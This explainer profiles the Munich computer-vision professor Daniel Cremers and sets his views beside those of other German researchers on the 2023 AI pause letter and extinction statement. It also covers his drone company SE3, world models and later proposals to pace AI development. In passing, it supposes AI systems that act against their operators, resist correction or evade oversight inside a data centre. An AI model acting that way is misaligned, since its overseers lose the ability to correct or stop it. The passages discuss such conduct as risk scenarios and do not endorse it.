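# Daniel Cremers on AI Risks, Hype and Extinction Warnings

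## Who Daniel Cremers is and what the 2023 warnings said

Daniel Cremers is a German computer scientist and a professor at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where his chair covers computer vision and artificial intelligence (AI). Computer vision is the part of AI that works out from the pixels of a photograph or video what is in front of the camera, how far away it is and how it moves. Cremers has won Germany's most prestigious research award for his work in this field, and he often explains AI to the German public in interviews and lectures. Some of those appearances touch on the dangers of AI, which two appeals brought to wide attention in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months (the "pause letter"). In May, the Center for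 AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (the "extinction statement").

### From physics to computer vision

Cremers came to computing from physics. According to his biography at the Technical University of Munich, he earned bachelor's degrees in mathematics and physics (both in 1994) and a master's degree in theoretical physics (1997) at Heidelberg, then a doctorate in computer science at Mannheim in 2002. His thesis dealt with segmentation, the task of finding an object's outline in an image. He gave the program statistics about the shapes that such objects usually have, so that it could complete an outline where the picture was noisy or something stood in the way. After two years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and one at Siemens's research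 laboratory in Princeton, he became an associate professor in Bonn in 2005. He moved to the Munich chair in 2009 and received the Leibniz Prize on 1 March 2016. (Two other computer scientists, Armin B. Cremers and Cas Cremers, share his surname, and their views are not his.)

Much of Cremers's research is about recovering a three-dimensional scene from flat pictures. When a camera moves sideways, near objects shift across the picture more than distant ones, so a program can compute a point's depth from its shift. The depth is Z = fb/d, where f is the camera's focal length, b is the distance it moved and d is the shift. But a robot or drone rarely has an exact measurement of how far it has moved. The program has to estimate its position and build a map at the same time, because each depends on the other. This is called simultaneous localization and mapping, or SLAM. In 2014, Cremers, Jakob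 Engel and Thomas Schöps published a SLAM method that needs only one camera and works directly on the brightness of the pixels, without first picking out corners and other landmarks. A year later, he and colleagues in Freiburg and Munich presented FlowNet, a neural network trained to estimate how each pixel moves from one image to the next.

This record makes him an authority on machine perception and on what machines fail to understand about physical space. His work does not centre on language models, the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT, or on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Neither is on the university's list of his research interests, which includes segmentation, self-driving cars and convex optimization. He can still judge many of the claims people make about language models, because they are neural networks and he has trained such networks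 for a decade. But a career in reconstructing scenes from images gives him little direct evidence about whether a system far more capable than its makers would let them correct it.

### Posts and companies

Cremers is also a director of the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), which TUM and LMU Munich run jointly, of the Munich Data Science Institute, and of the Munich unit of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, according to *Daniel Cremers*, a 2025 profile by GESDA. He sits on the Anticipation Committee of GESDA, a Geneva foundation. He has co-founded several companies. His university biography lists the startup Artisense as the most recent, but it was written before the newest one was founded.

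The newest is SE3, a Munich company that he founded with two of his doctoral students, Lukas Köstler and Simon Klenk, and where he is chief science officer. *SE3, a German startup building 'spatial intelligence' for military drones* (Kahn, 2026) reported on 12 November 2026 that SE3 had raised $30 million in a round led by Accel, less than five months after it announced its first €5.5 million. Its software for drones and other unmanned military vehicles merges video and sensor data from many machines into one three-dimensional map of the battlefield. Soldiers can query the map or give the drones orders in plain language. SE3 has contracts with the German armed forces, and its technology is already in use in Ukraine. The company says it has shipped thousands of systems in two years, according to *Munich’s SE3 raises $30M to give Europe’s drones spatial intelligence* (Stanciuc, 2026).

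Language models play a limited role in this product. Classical vision algorithms first reduce the sensor data to a database, which a language model then queries. A conventional planning program calculates flight paths for drones. Feeding the raw data to the model "wouldn't work at all", Köstler told Kahn. Cremers said in the Technical University of Munich's *How autonomous systems learn to understand their environment* (2026) that the company's technology should "truly understand the three-dimensional world".

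He therefore has a commercial interest in the claim that general-purpose language models have a poor grasp of physical space, and that claim bears on the wider debate. It may well be right, and he was working on three-dimensional vision long before SE3 existed. The company's military business is also relevant to the debate because, as Kahn noted, some AI researchers have long been uneasy about such work. In Kahn's article, Köstler replied that strict export laws leave the decision to an elected parliament. Kahn added that the software can make a drone's takeoff wait for a human operator's approval, but did not quote Cremers on either point.

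### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 immediately, for at least six months, while AI research in general continued. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The letter also asked governments for measures including regulators responsible for AI, tracking of large computing facilities, and liability for harm.

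The institute mainly argued that AI development was moving too fast. It wrote that laboratories had entered an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It also raised four very different questions: whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, whether to automate away all jobs, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might one day replace people, and whether to risk losing control of civilization.

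The institute knew that many people would call this hype. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it replied that it assumed AI could compete with the best humans at almost any task, and sooner than many had expected. "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this", it added. It thought that even sceptics had reason for concern, because malicious people could already do harm with existing systems. It cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers showed that a model for designing medicines could propose new biochemical weapons instead. To define "more powerful than GPT-4", it suggested a threshold for the total computation used in a training run.

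Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting, among others, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Both signed it, as did Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the letter had more than 1,100 signatories by 29 March.

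### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to compare that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The organisation deliberately kept the statement short. In a brief preamble, it explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts took them seriously.

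Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed, as did Bengio and Russell. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were more surprising signatories, because they led the companies building these systems. Leaders from Meta had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. The Future of Life Institute had been less careful at first, and pranksters added false names to its list after a draft leaked onto social media.

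Signatories of the pause letter backed a particular measure, with a threshold, a minimum duration and a fallback if the laboratories refused. The extinction statement committed its signatories to much less, since it contains no probability, date or proposal. This helps explain how a company head could sign it and carry on training larger models. A person could accept the statement but reject the pause as unworkable, or want a pause because of disinformation or lost jobs while thinking extinction far-fetched.

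Later appeals have been both stronger and milder. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. In July 2026 employees of several AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down for now (Fortune, 2026).

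### Four things that "AI risk" can mean

Debates about these appeals often go wrong because people use the word "risk" for several dangers. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term describes how bad the outcome would be, whatever the cause. Loss of control, misuse and everyday error are causes, and each can do small or large damage.

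An autonomous drone can illustrate all three. If it misjudges the distance to a wall and crashes, it has made an everyday error. Language models make a similar kind of error when they hallucinate, inventing output that looks as plausible as output grounded in data. If somebody sends the drone to attack a crowd, the harm comes from misuse, and the drone may work exactly as its designers intended. Loss of control would mean that the drone acts against its operators' intentions and they can no longer correct or stop it. None of these examples is an existential risk. Linking one of them to human extinction requires a further argument, for example that a far more capable system could resist correction everywhere at once, or that an AI system could help a small group design a pandemic.

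A person can consistently accept some of these dangers and doubt others. A researcher may worry greatly about forged videos but regard a machine that escapes its makers as science fiction. Another may expect small losses of control, in a trading program or a swarm of drones, but not think they could lead to the end of humanity. The Center for AI Safety's press release similarly distinguished immediate risks, such as malicious use and misinformation, from the danger that future AI could threaten human existence. But its one-sentence statement mentions only extinction, not how AI might cause it. A biologist who fears engineered pathogens and a computer scientist who fears loss of control could both sign it, so a signature doesn't show which danger the signer has in mind.

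### Whether Cremers signed

Cremers does not appear in Careersettler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's copy of the early list for the pause letter. He is also not among the fifty people whom the Center for AI Safety shows first beneath the extinction statement. It is still unknown whether he signed either text, because both lists are incomplete. The blog's copy has 1,341 entries, some of them duplicates, which is about 4 percent of the 31,810 signatures the Future of Life Institute counts. The extinction statement has far more than fifty signatories.

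Even if a complete search confirmed that Cremers did not sign, that would not show that he disagreed. The Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and company people before it published its letter, and there is no record of whether it asked him. People also don't sign because they dislike one phrase or open letters in general, or because they never get round to it. As an example with invented figures, suppose that one in ten of the researchers who agreed with the extinction statement signed it, and that nobody else did. If there was a 50 percent chance that a given researcher agreed, learning that the researcher had not signed lowers that chance only to about 47 percent.

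His field does not predict his view either. Phillip Isola of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who also works on computer vision, did sign the pause letter, and explained his reasons to two MIT students who were studying what the early signatories believed. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 of them, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. The sample was small and self-selected. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. They mostly wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi of Rice University signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

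## What Cremers has said about hype, danger and AI's next steps

Cremers has talked about AI in public every year since at least 2021, but few written sources give his own words. The useful ones are two lecture abstracts from 2023 and 2025, a two-sentence quotation from a 2024 interview, and a remark in a 2026 press release about his company. For most of his other appearances, the best written evidence is a short news item from MCML, the research centre he co-directs. These items are meant to announce that one of its directors has been in the media, so they could easily leave out a doubt or worry he raised in a long conversation.

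### Lectures and interviews up to early 2025

His earliest appearances came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and were mostly about research. When he spoke at a TEDx event in Munich, the organisers, TEDxTUM (2021), called computer vision "full of unsolved problems". In August 2022, he and Bernd Bischl, another MCML director, gave an interview to the Munich daily *Süddeutsche Zeitung* for an article called "Wie Computer denken" ("How computers think"). According to MCML (2022), they talked about the future of AI research in Munich and the centre's growing role in it. The German teaser, which MCML (2022) reprinted, makes bigger promises, though nothing ties its wording to Cremers: the centre is to help people detect cancer, predict waves of online outrage and understand climate change.

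Cremers gave a public lecture on the past and future of AI at the Deutsches Museum in Munich on 25 October 2023, seven months after the pause letter. In his first-person abstract (Deutsches Museum, *Vergangenheit und Zukunft der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, 2023), he noted that AI awakens hopes and expectations, but also worries and fears. He did not say which fears he meant or whether he thought them justified. He then outlined the lecture, from the old dream of thinking machines to the breakthrough of neural networks and current research in Munich.

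The lecture seems to have kept to that plan. MCML (2023) summarised it as a talk about chess computers, the basics of machine learning, and how a self-driving car tells the road from everything else. The summary contains nothing about risk, but it is only one paragraph long. The museum streamed the lecture on YouTube, and a recording would be much better evidence of whether he returned to the fears.

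In a more philosophical conversation with Josef Griesbauer, a professor at Kempten University of Applied Sciences, Cremers discussed the nature of intelligence, free will, the importance of emotions, and AI's possible future effects. These subjects relate to the debate about loss of control, since people often ask whether a machine could want anything. The conversation appeared on Griesbauer's YouTube channel, and MCML's *Daniel Cremers About AI and Machine Learning* (2024) announced it in February of that year. MCML quoted neither man, so Cremers's answers are not in the written record.

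In the summer of 2024, Cremers sat on a panel about the future of AI at the first Munich AI Day, which also discussed whether society accepts the technology. The press release on idw, a German news service for science, names him as a panellist but does not quote him. Its most memorable line, "the biggest risk with AI is not being there", comes from Markus Blume, the Bavarian science minister, who shared the stage with Cremers. In February 2025, Cremers joined a symposium on generative AI in Paris during the international AI Action Summit. MCML's *Daniel Cremers at AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the symposium's subjects as mathematical foundations, ways of scaling the systems up, and uses in science and the arts.

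### Truth, reconstruction and hallucination

Cremers came closest to naming a danger in a lecture at the Bavarian Academy of Fine Arts (Bayerische Akademie der Schönen Künste) on 4 December 2025. The academy announced it in *Vortragsreihe »Die Wahrheit der Kunst in Zeiten der Täuschung«* (2025) under a title that translates as "Truth and deception in artificial intelligence: reconstruction and hallucination of four-dimensional worlds", where the fourth dimension is time.

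The abstract that the Bayerische Akademie der Schönen Künste published bears the initials D.C., so Cremers presumably wrote it, although it refers to him in the third person. He writes that programs can now use photographs and video to build digital replicas of real places, in which geometry, light and motion add up to what he calls a measurable truth. Generative AI, by contrast, produces images and whole worlds that never existed and that nobody can trace to an origin. He thinks this fundamentally changes the relationship between perception, memory and invention, and he closes by asking who still decides what is true once algorithms begin to imagine things themselves.

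This concern about truth overlaps with disinformation but is not the same. The academy's introduction to the lecture series mentions deepfakes and "alternative facts", but Cremers's abstract mentions neither. A deepfake requires someone who wants to deceive, whereas a program can mix measured and invented material even when everyone involved is honest.

A street scene, which is an illustration and not an example from his lecture, can show how that happens. Two cameras stand 0.5 metres apart, each with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A lamppost appears 10 pixels further to one side in the first picture than in the second. The formula for depth from the previous section, Z = fb/d, puts it at 1,000 × 0.5 / 10 = 50 metres. This is reconstruction, because the distance follows from measurements and geometry. The result can be wrong, but anyone can work out by how much. If the program misjudges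 the shift by one pixel, the calculated distance will be about 45 or 56 metres. For an object 5 metres away, which shifts by 100 pixels, the same error changes the result by only about 5 centimetres.

Suppose a parked van hides a doorway from the second camera. The first camera still records the doorway's direction, but there is no shift to measure, so every distance beyond the van fits the picture equally well. A trained model can fill in a number anyway. It has processed thousands of street scenes, in which house fronts usually continue in a straight line, so it might put the doorway at 30 metres. That may well be right. But if this house stands four metres further back, the mistake can't be detected from the two pictures, and on the finished map the guessed doorway looks as solid as the measured lamppost. The guessed distance is a hallucination because it came from other street scenes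 rather than a measurement, even if it is correct by luck or because the street is typical.

Even a genuine reconstruction of a moving scene can contain some guesswork, which makes the boundary between the two harder to draw. A single camera that moves sideways can replace two, but only if the scene stays still between the pictures. A car that drives alongside the camera at the same speed does not shift between the pictures, so the formula would put it infinitely far away. To correct this, the program needs an assumption about how the car is moving, which it may have learned from other traffic.

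Researchers also want to use fewer pictures. TUM's *From two images to a 3D object* (2024) describes a method from Munich that produces precise 3D models of objects from only two camera positions, even in natural surroundings. Earlier methods needed hundreds of positions or laboratory conditions. Two positions provide direct depth measurements for less of the object, so a program has to infer the rest from other information, such as shading or assumptions about shape.

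Someone watching a video risks believing in an event that never happened, while a drone or a soldier risks a more ordinary kind of error. SE3's software lets emergency responders ask a three-dimensional map which roads are passable, according to idw's *Startup SE3 Labs* (2026). If no camera has seen a stretch of road, any answer about it is a guess, and the person asking needs to know that. The map could mark which parts are measured and which are filled in, which would give at least a partial technical answer to "who decides what is true". This would not help with a video shared without such marks.

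### Extinction, a pause and other dangers

Cremers is not known to have commented on human extinction from AI, the pause letter or the extinction statement. When the pause letter was in the news, the university interviewed his colleague Urs Gasser about it (TUM, 2023).

Cremers has said slightly more about immediate dangers, though mostly indirectly. His comments on routine work bear on jobs. "The goal of AI is to make our lives easier", he told the university in an interview that MCML's *Daniel Cremers on AI's Role in Improving Lives* (2024) reported in December, adding that he hoped it would help "especially with routine tasks". People who earn their living from such tasks may worry about losing their jobs, but he is not on record as either warning about unemployment or dismissing that worry.

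In the same item, MCML says that his work emphasises reliable, user-friendly systems and addresses ethical challenges and effects on society. This description suggests that unreliable systems concern him, as one would expect of someone who has worked on self-driving cars for years. It does not identify any specific ethical challenges.

Dependence on foreign companies has come up in connection with Cremers at least twice, though neither occasion amounted to a warning about it. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, he, Bischl and their fellow director Thomas Seidl discussed research priorities, the contest for talent and the role of technology companies on Industrial AI Podcast's *MCML* (2022). In their description of *MCML*, the hosts also ask how universities should cope with competition from Meta, Alphabet and Amazon's cloud business. In May 2026 he set out what Germany must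 do to stay competitive in AI. Someone can want Germany to compete without having dependence in mind, because a country can have excellent researchers and successful start-ups and still rent its most important models from California.

He is not on record as naming fraud or other deliberate misuse as a danger of AI, or loss of control.

### World models instead of ChatGPT

There is also no record of Cremers calling a particular claim about AI exaggerated. The nearest thing is a forecast he made in a May 2026 interview with the technology channel Everlast AI. MCML's *Daniel Cremers Featured in Everlast AI* (2026) describes the interview as being about why the next major breakthrough "will not be ChatGPT, but World Models". According to that summary, he said AI's future relies on systems that understand and predict the three-dimensional physical world, which robots and self-driving cars need.

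If the summary is fair, Cremers thinks people expect too much from chatbots, but not from AI as a whole. He expects the breakthrough to come from another part of the field, where he works and has a company.

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. A world model learns to predict the next state of a scene from its present state and an action. A car could use one to compare braking with swerving: it predicts where every vehicle and pedestrian would be a second after each manoeuvre, repeats this for the following seconds, and chooses the manoeuvre with the best outcome. If the predictions are good, the car can discover in simulation that swerving would hit a cyclist. In the press release about SE3, Cremers described what such understanding involves: how "objects, buildings, streets, or terrain features relate to one another spatially". (The remark there that generative AI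 reaches its limits in the physical world is the university's.)

Other researchers share the basic intuition. Martial Hebert, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and a roboticist for more than four decades, told Fortune (2026) that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug. To do that, a robot has to handle the geometry of the scene, the motion of its hand and its contact with the mug, which he considers much more complex than predicting the next word.

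They disagree more about what a world model should contain. Vincent Sitzmann of MIT expects world models to solve visual problems directly, without intermediate steps such as segmentation and 3D reconstruction, which researchers have spent decades refining. *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* (Woods, 2026) quotes him as writing, "I believe that computer vision as we know it is about to go away". Cremers wrote his doctoral thesis on segmentation, and SE3's product is built around an explicit 3D map, so world models could be the next breakthrough and still make much of his life's work obsolete. This makes his forecast a little less self-serving than it looks, though that depends on which kind of world model he had in mind, which MCML's summary doesn't specify.

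He also said in the interview that his team had anticipated the ideas behind AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, years before DeepMind. He was probably thinking of a 2016 paper with Vladimir Golkov and others, which used a neural network to predict which parts of a protein touch each other. DeepMind first entered AlphaFold in a public contest in 2018. The example partly fits his argument, because AlphaFold was a major breakthrough that did not come from a chatbot.

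Taken literally, the forecast has held up poorly in the months since the interview. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple, game-like environments without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things out, and then plan. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people could solve all of the environments when the test came out in March 2026, while the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79 percent on the standard setup, Mowshowitz wrote in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

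These are general-purpose models, and one of them comes from the company behind ChatGPT. To do well on such a test, a model has to predict what its next move will change, which is world modelling on a very small scale. General-purpose models seem able to acquire that ability without a separate breakthrough. However, the games are abstract and turn-based, with no blurred images or slippery cups and no time limit on each move. We can therefore infer little from a score of 79 percent about whether a model could steer a drone through a forest.

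Self-driving cars are a better test of that, and Cremers compared Tesla with Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, in the same interview, though MCML did not report which he favoured. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). The analysis is Waymo's own, but it covers a large distance, and the cars now give more than half a million rides a week. Systems designed for driving can evidently already handle a good deal of the physical world.

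On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, and it paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

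The freeway incidents support Cremers's view that driving is still unsolved, but they may not support his explanation of why. A car can locate a patrol car to the centimetre and still fail to recognise that the officer inside wants everyone to stay behind. Recognising that takes knowledge of people and their rules, which language models have plenty of. If this was the problem (the cause may have been more mundane), the next advance in driving could come from combining language models with world models. SE3 already does this, with a language model that queries a three-dimensional map. Cremers's contrast between ChatGPT and world models is probably too sharp, though he is right that skill with words does not by itself produce skill with objects.

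### What the forecast implies about risk

Cremers's forecast in the interview is about which technology will advance next, and it doesn't settle how much harm AI could do. The lack of a basic grasp of space in today's most famous systems would show that the extinction warnings are hype only if an AI system had to understand space to do great damage. A robot or a drone would need that understanding, but a system that forges documents or attacks computer networks would not. The drug-design model that proposed biochemical weapons in 2022 did not need to see a room in depth, and a system would not need to handle physical objects to evade its operators inside a data centre.

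Someone else could accept the same forecast and become more worried. A machine that predicts the physical consequences of its actions can plan better, whatever its goal. According to idw, SE3 wants drones to navigate and act independently in war zones without GPS signals. Better spatial understanding should make these drones crash less often and misidentify fewer objects, but it would also make them more effective for anyone who wanted to misuse them. Whether it makes loss of control more likely depends on other things, including who can override the machine and whether it reliably obeys. A good world model could even help operators keep control by letting them see the predicted result of a plan before they approve it.

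The forecast, as MCML reported it, also has no date. Governments have time to write rules for autonomous machines if world models are twenty years away, but very little if they are two years away. The ARC-AGI-3 results are a reason not to count on the longer period, because the leading models could do almost nothing on that test in March and could do most of it eight months later.

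## How other German researchers judge the same warnings

Several of Cremers's colleagues in Germany have commented on the warnings of 2023 or the dangers they describe, and they disagree with one another. Some consider the warnings hype or a distraction. Others accept that AI is dangerous but think a pause is the wrong remedy, and a few think even the most extreme risks deserve attention now. These positions overlap, and Antonio Krüger, who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), partly shares two of them.

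### The warnings as hype or distraction

Georg Rehm, who works on language technology at DFKI, gave the bluntest verdict. On 29 March 2023 a member of a mailing list for web researchers wrote that it was time to pause and reflect when hundreds of experts sounded the alarm. Rehm (2023) replied the next morning, "This letter is nothing but hype". He gave no reasons of his own but recommended a critique by Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Bender mainly argued that the harm comes from the people and companies who build and use AI, for example when they concentrate power or pollute the supply of information, not from machines that become too powerful.

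Urs Gasser, who holds TUM's chair of public policy and governance, argued that the letter was a distraction in *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help*, a TUM interview from 3 April 2023. He complained that it again warned of artificial general intelligence, a machine with broadly human-like abilities, when products already entering the market needed more careful discussion. The letter focused on the successors of GPT-4, he said, while ChatGPT was already multiplying misinformation and bias.

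That is a fair criticism of the letter's emphasis, but "nothing but hype" goes too far. The Future of Life Institute also asked for outside audits, liability and AI regulators, all of which would help with the failures of existing products. Gasser himself wants audits and clear legal rules. The charge also depends on worry about extinction taking attention away from present harms, and neither man offered evidence that it does.

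Krüger also rejects the extinction scenario. In June 2023, about two weeks after the extinction statement, the technology site ComputerBase interviewed him under a headline that translates as "Why AI won't wipe out humanity and how open source helps", according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Warum KI nicht die Menschheit auslöscht und wieso Open Source hilft* (2023). Editors usually write headlines, so he may not have chosen the unqualified "won't". But when the Bavarian broadcaster BR24 asked him two years later whether AI was killing our future, he said no and spoke of its economic potential for Europe, according to Saarland University (2025).

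Reinhard Heil and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology have studied the sceptics' case more systematically. In 2024 and 2025 they examined whether AI could escape control and threaten humanity, in a project described in ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*. They planned a literature study, a survey of experts and interviews, and in 2026 they published a review of the unstated assumptions behind such scenarios.

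Looking for assumptions is a sensible way to test the warnings. Anyone who warns that today's language models could lead to human extinction has to assume, for example, that AI becomes far more capable, that such a system pursues harmful goals, that nobody stops it in time and that the damage reaches everyone. If each step had a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened (an invented figure), the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. A sceptic can reasonably object when a warning leaves these steps out. But a 6 percent chance of extinction would be terrifying, so a sceptic who calls the warning hype has to show that at least one step is very unlikely, not just that there are many assumptions.

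Björn Ommer of LMU objects to a different exaggeration, the industry's belief in ever larger models. In December 2023 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* portrayed him as fighting the industry's megalomania, and MCML summed up his approach as making models smaller but smarter. His group developed the image generator Stable Diffusion, which shows how that can work. It runs on a good home computer partly because it does most of its computation on a compressed version of the picture and expands the result at the end. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, compression reduces 786,432 colour values to 16,384 numbers, a factor of 48.

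Recent progress partly supports Ommer. In Science Media Center Germany's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), the transcript of a press briefing on 25 August, the Tübingen safety researcher Jonas Geiping credited the breakthrough of the past two years to reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for each task it solves. This training turned models that could not do mathematics into models with a university-level grasp of it, so the gain came from a better method as well as from size. The dangers could still be large on Ommer's view, because a clever small model could do as much harm as a large one and would be harder for regulators to track.

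### Safeguards instead of a pause

Gasser agrees with one of the pause letter's main premises. He told the university that probably nobody knows how to train extremely powerful systems so that they are always reliable, honest and harmless. But he doesn't think a pause would help anyone find out. He would rather developers advance the technology step by step and adjust the safeguards as they go.

Gasser wants society to ban some applications outright, such as autonomous weapons. For the rest, he wants risk management from development through to use, with stricter requirements where an application could do more damage. A program that recommends films would face few requirements, while one that helps to choose a cancer treatment would face many. He also supports independent audits, which he compares to car inspections, but he expects them to be harder because some AI systems keep changing while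 people use them. Many tools already existed in 2023. Gasser pointed to more than 400 linked to the OECD's AI principles and to a 70-page American guideline on bias, but he was concerned with whether anyone would apply them.

Krüger holds a similar view but puts more emphasis on engineering. He represented the German government among the 96 experts who worked on an international report on AI safety. When it came out, he said in DFKI's *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) that he saw the greatest danger in faulty AI. In his view, if a system that people rely on every day does not work as they intend, it could gradually influence society without their noticing. He wants Germany and Europe to invest more in safety technology and not rely on regulation alone.

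One technology he recommends combines neural networks with formal knowledge about the world. In a hospital, for example, a neural network could read a patient's notes and suggest a dose, while a fixed rule blocks anything above the permitted maximum. The rule works however badly the network misreads the notes, but it protects the patient only against errors that somebody foresaw. In the extinction debate, people who fear loss of control also worry about AI that "does not work as we intend", but they imagine a far more capable system.

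Daniel Sonntag, a scientific director at DFKI, takes a similar view to Gasser and Krüger but sounds more alarmed. Müller interviewed him at a 2026 conference in Bremen for *We're Deploying Systems Faster Than We Can Build Safeguards*. Sonntag said that AI agents, which plan tasks and write code on their own, clearly make harmful activity easier, and that researchers need more time to build safeguards before highly autonomous systems come into wide use. He thinks good regulation "buys time" for this work. He compared his argument to that of Stuart Russell, who signed both warnings in 2023.

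Sonntag wants time between building a system and letting the public use it. He did not ask for a halt to training or mention extinction. The delay would protect a patient from an untested diagnostic program, but it would help less if a model caused trouble while its developers were still testing it.

### Severe risk as a gamble

Sven Nyholm, a philosopher who is professor of the ethics of AI at LMU and leads MCML's research on the subject, takes the extreme outcomes more seriously. In The Creative Process' *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, he describes an "AI wager" in which people are betting that AI will solve many of their problems and, "at the extreme end", gambling with the future of humanity. He gives no probability of losing, but the comparison is still useful because nobody can recover from extinction and bet again, and most of the people who would lose did not agree to the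 bet.

Declining the bet also has a downside. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later, and he expects AI to speed up such cures. Nyholm's wager therefore doesn't imply that anyone should stop, but it makes the size of the risk, and who gets to decide on it, very important.

At least one German professor of machine learning, Frank Hutter of the University of Freiburg, signed the extinction statement. His name appears in a copy of the Center for AI Safety's list from 31 May 2023. Hutter works on programs that design and tune other learning programs. He heads the Freiburg unit of ELLIS, a European network, and Cremers is a director of its Munich unit.

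Hutter's signature alone reveals little about his reasons, but a year later he co-wrote a warning to world leaders before an AI safety summit, together with the computer-vision researchers Trevor Darrell and Philip Torr (University of Oxford, 2024). Torr expected the benefits of AI to outweigh its downsides if people proceed carefully. He saw its possible use by governments and companies to control society as one of the biggest immediate risks. A researcher from Cremers's field could therefore co-write such a warning while worrying more about surveillance than about runaway machines.

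### Whether a pause can work

Gasser objected to the pause letter on practical grounds. He said that nobody could enforce a moratorium worldwide and that six months was too short to put the proposed rules in place. Three years later, people inside the AI companies began to ask for something milder. In July 2026, employees called for tools to pace AI development. In September, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He said that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer.

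Like Gasser, Amodei rejects a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. Gasser could probably support much of that. Amodei also proposes a "speed limit" on using each new model to build the next one, since AI that improves AI could otherwise advance too fast for anyone to check.

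Parekh (2026) writes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the law would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is starting with 14 days and has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. How much a wait slows a company depends on what it does in the meantime. If a company needs 120 days to develop a successor with its newest model, a 60-day wait would stretch this to 180 days if all work stopped, or to 150 if work continued at half speed with the previous model. A 14-day wait at half speed would bring the total to 127 days, a delay of only a week.

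Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks these steps are much too small. He and his fellow forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. They want companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, while governments negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, they would have development resume, but only as fast as needed to keep China from winning.

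Gasser's point about enforcement therefore still stands. Amodei accepts it, and Lifland's plan depends on a treaty to overcome it. Amodei mentions that Washington has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline provides no way to verify that a laboratory has stopped training. If Ommer is right about small models, verification is even harder. The Future of Life Institute wanted to define its pause by the amount of computation in a training run, but a better method could produce a dangerous model below any such limit.

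The objection about the six months is weaker, because it can equally support a longer pause. Gasser's better argument is that people won't learn how to make AI safe just by having more time. Amodei's plan at least gives companies something to do with the time, though they would have to do it while competing with one another.

### Whether loss of control is a present concern

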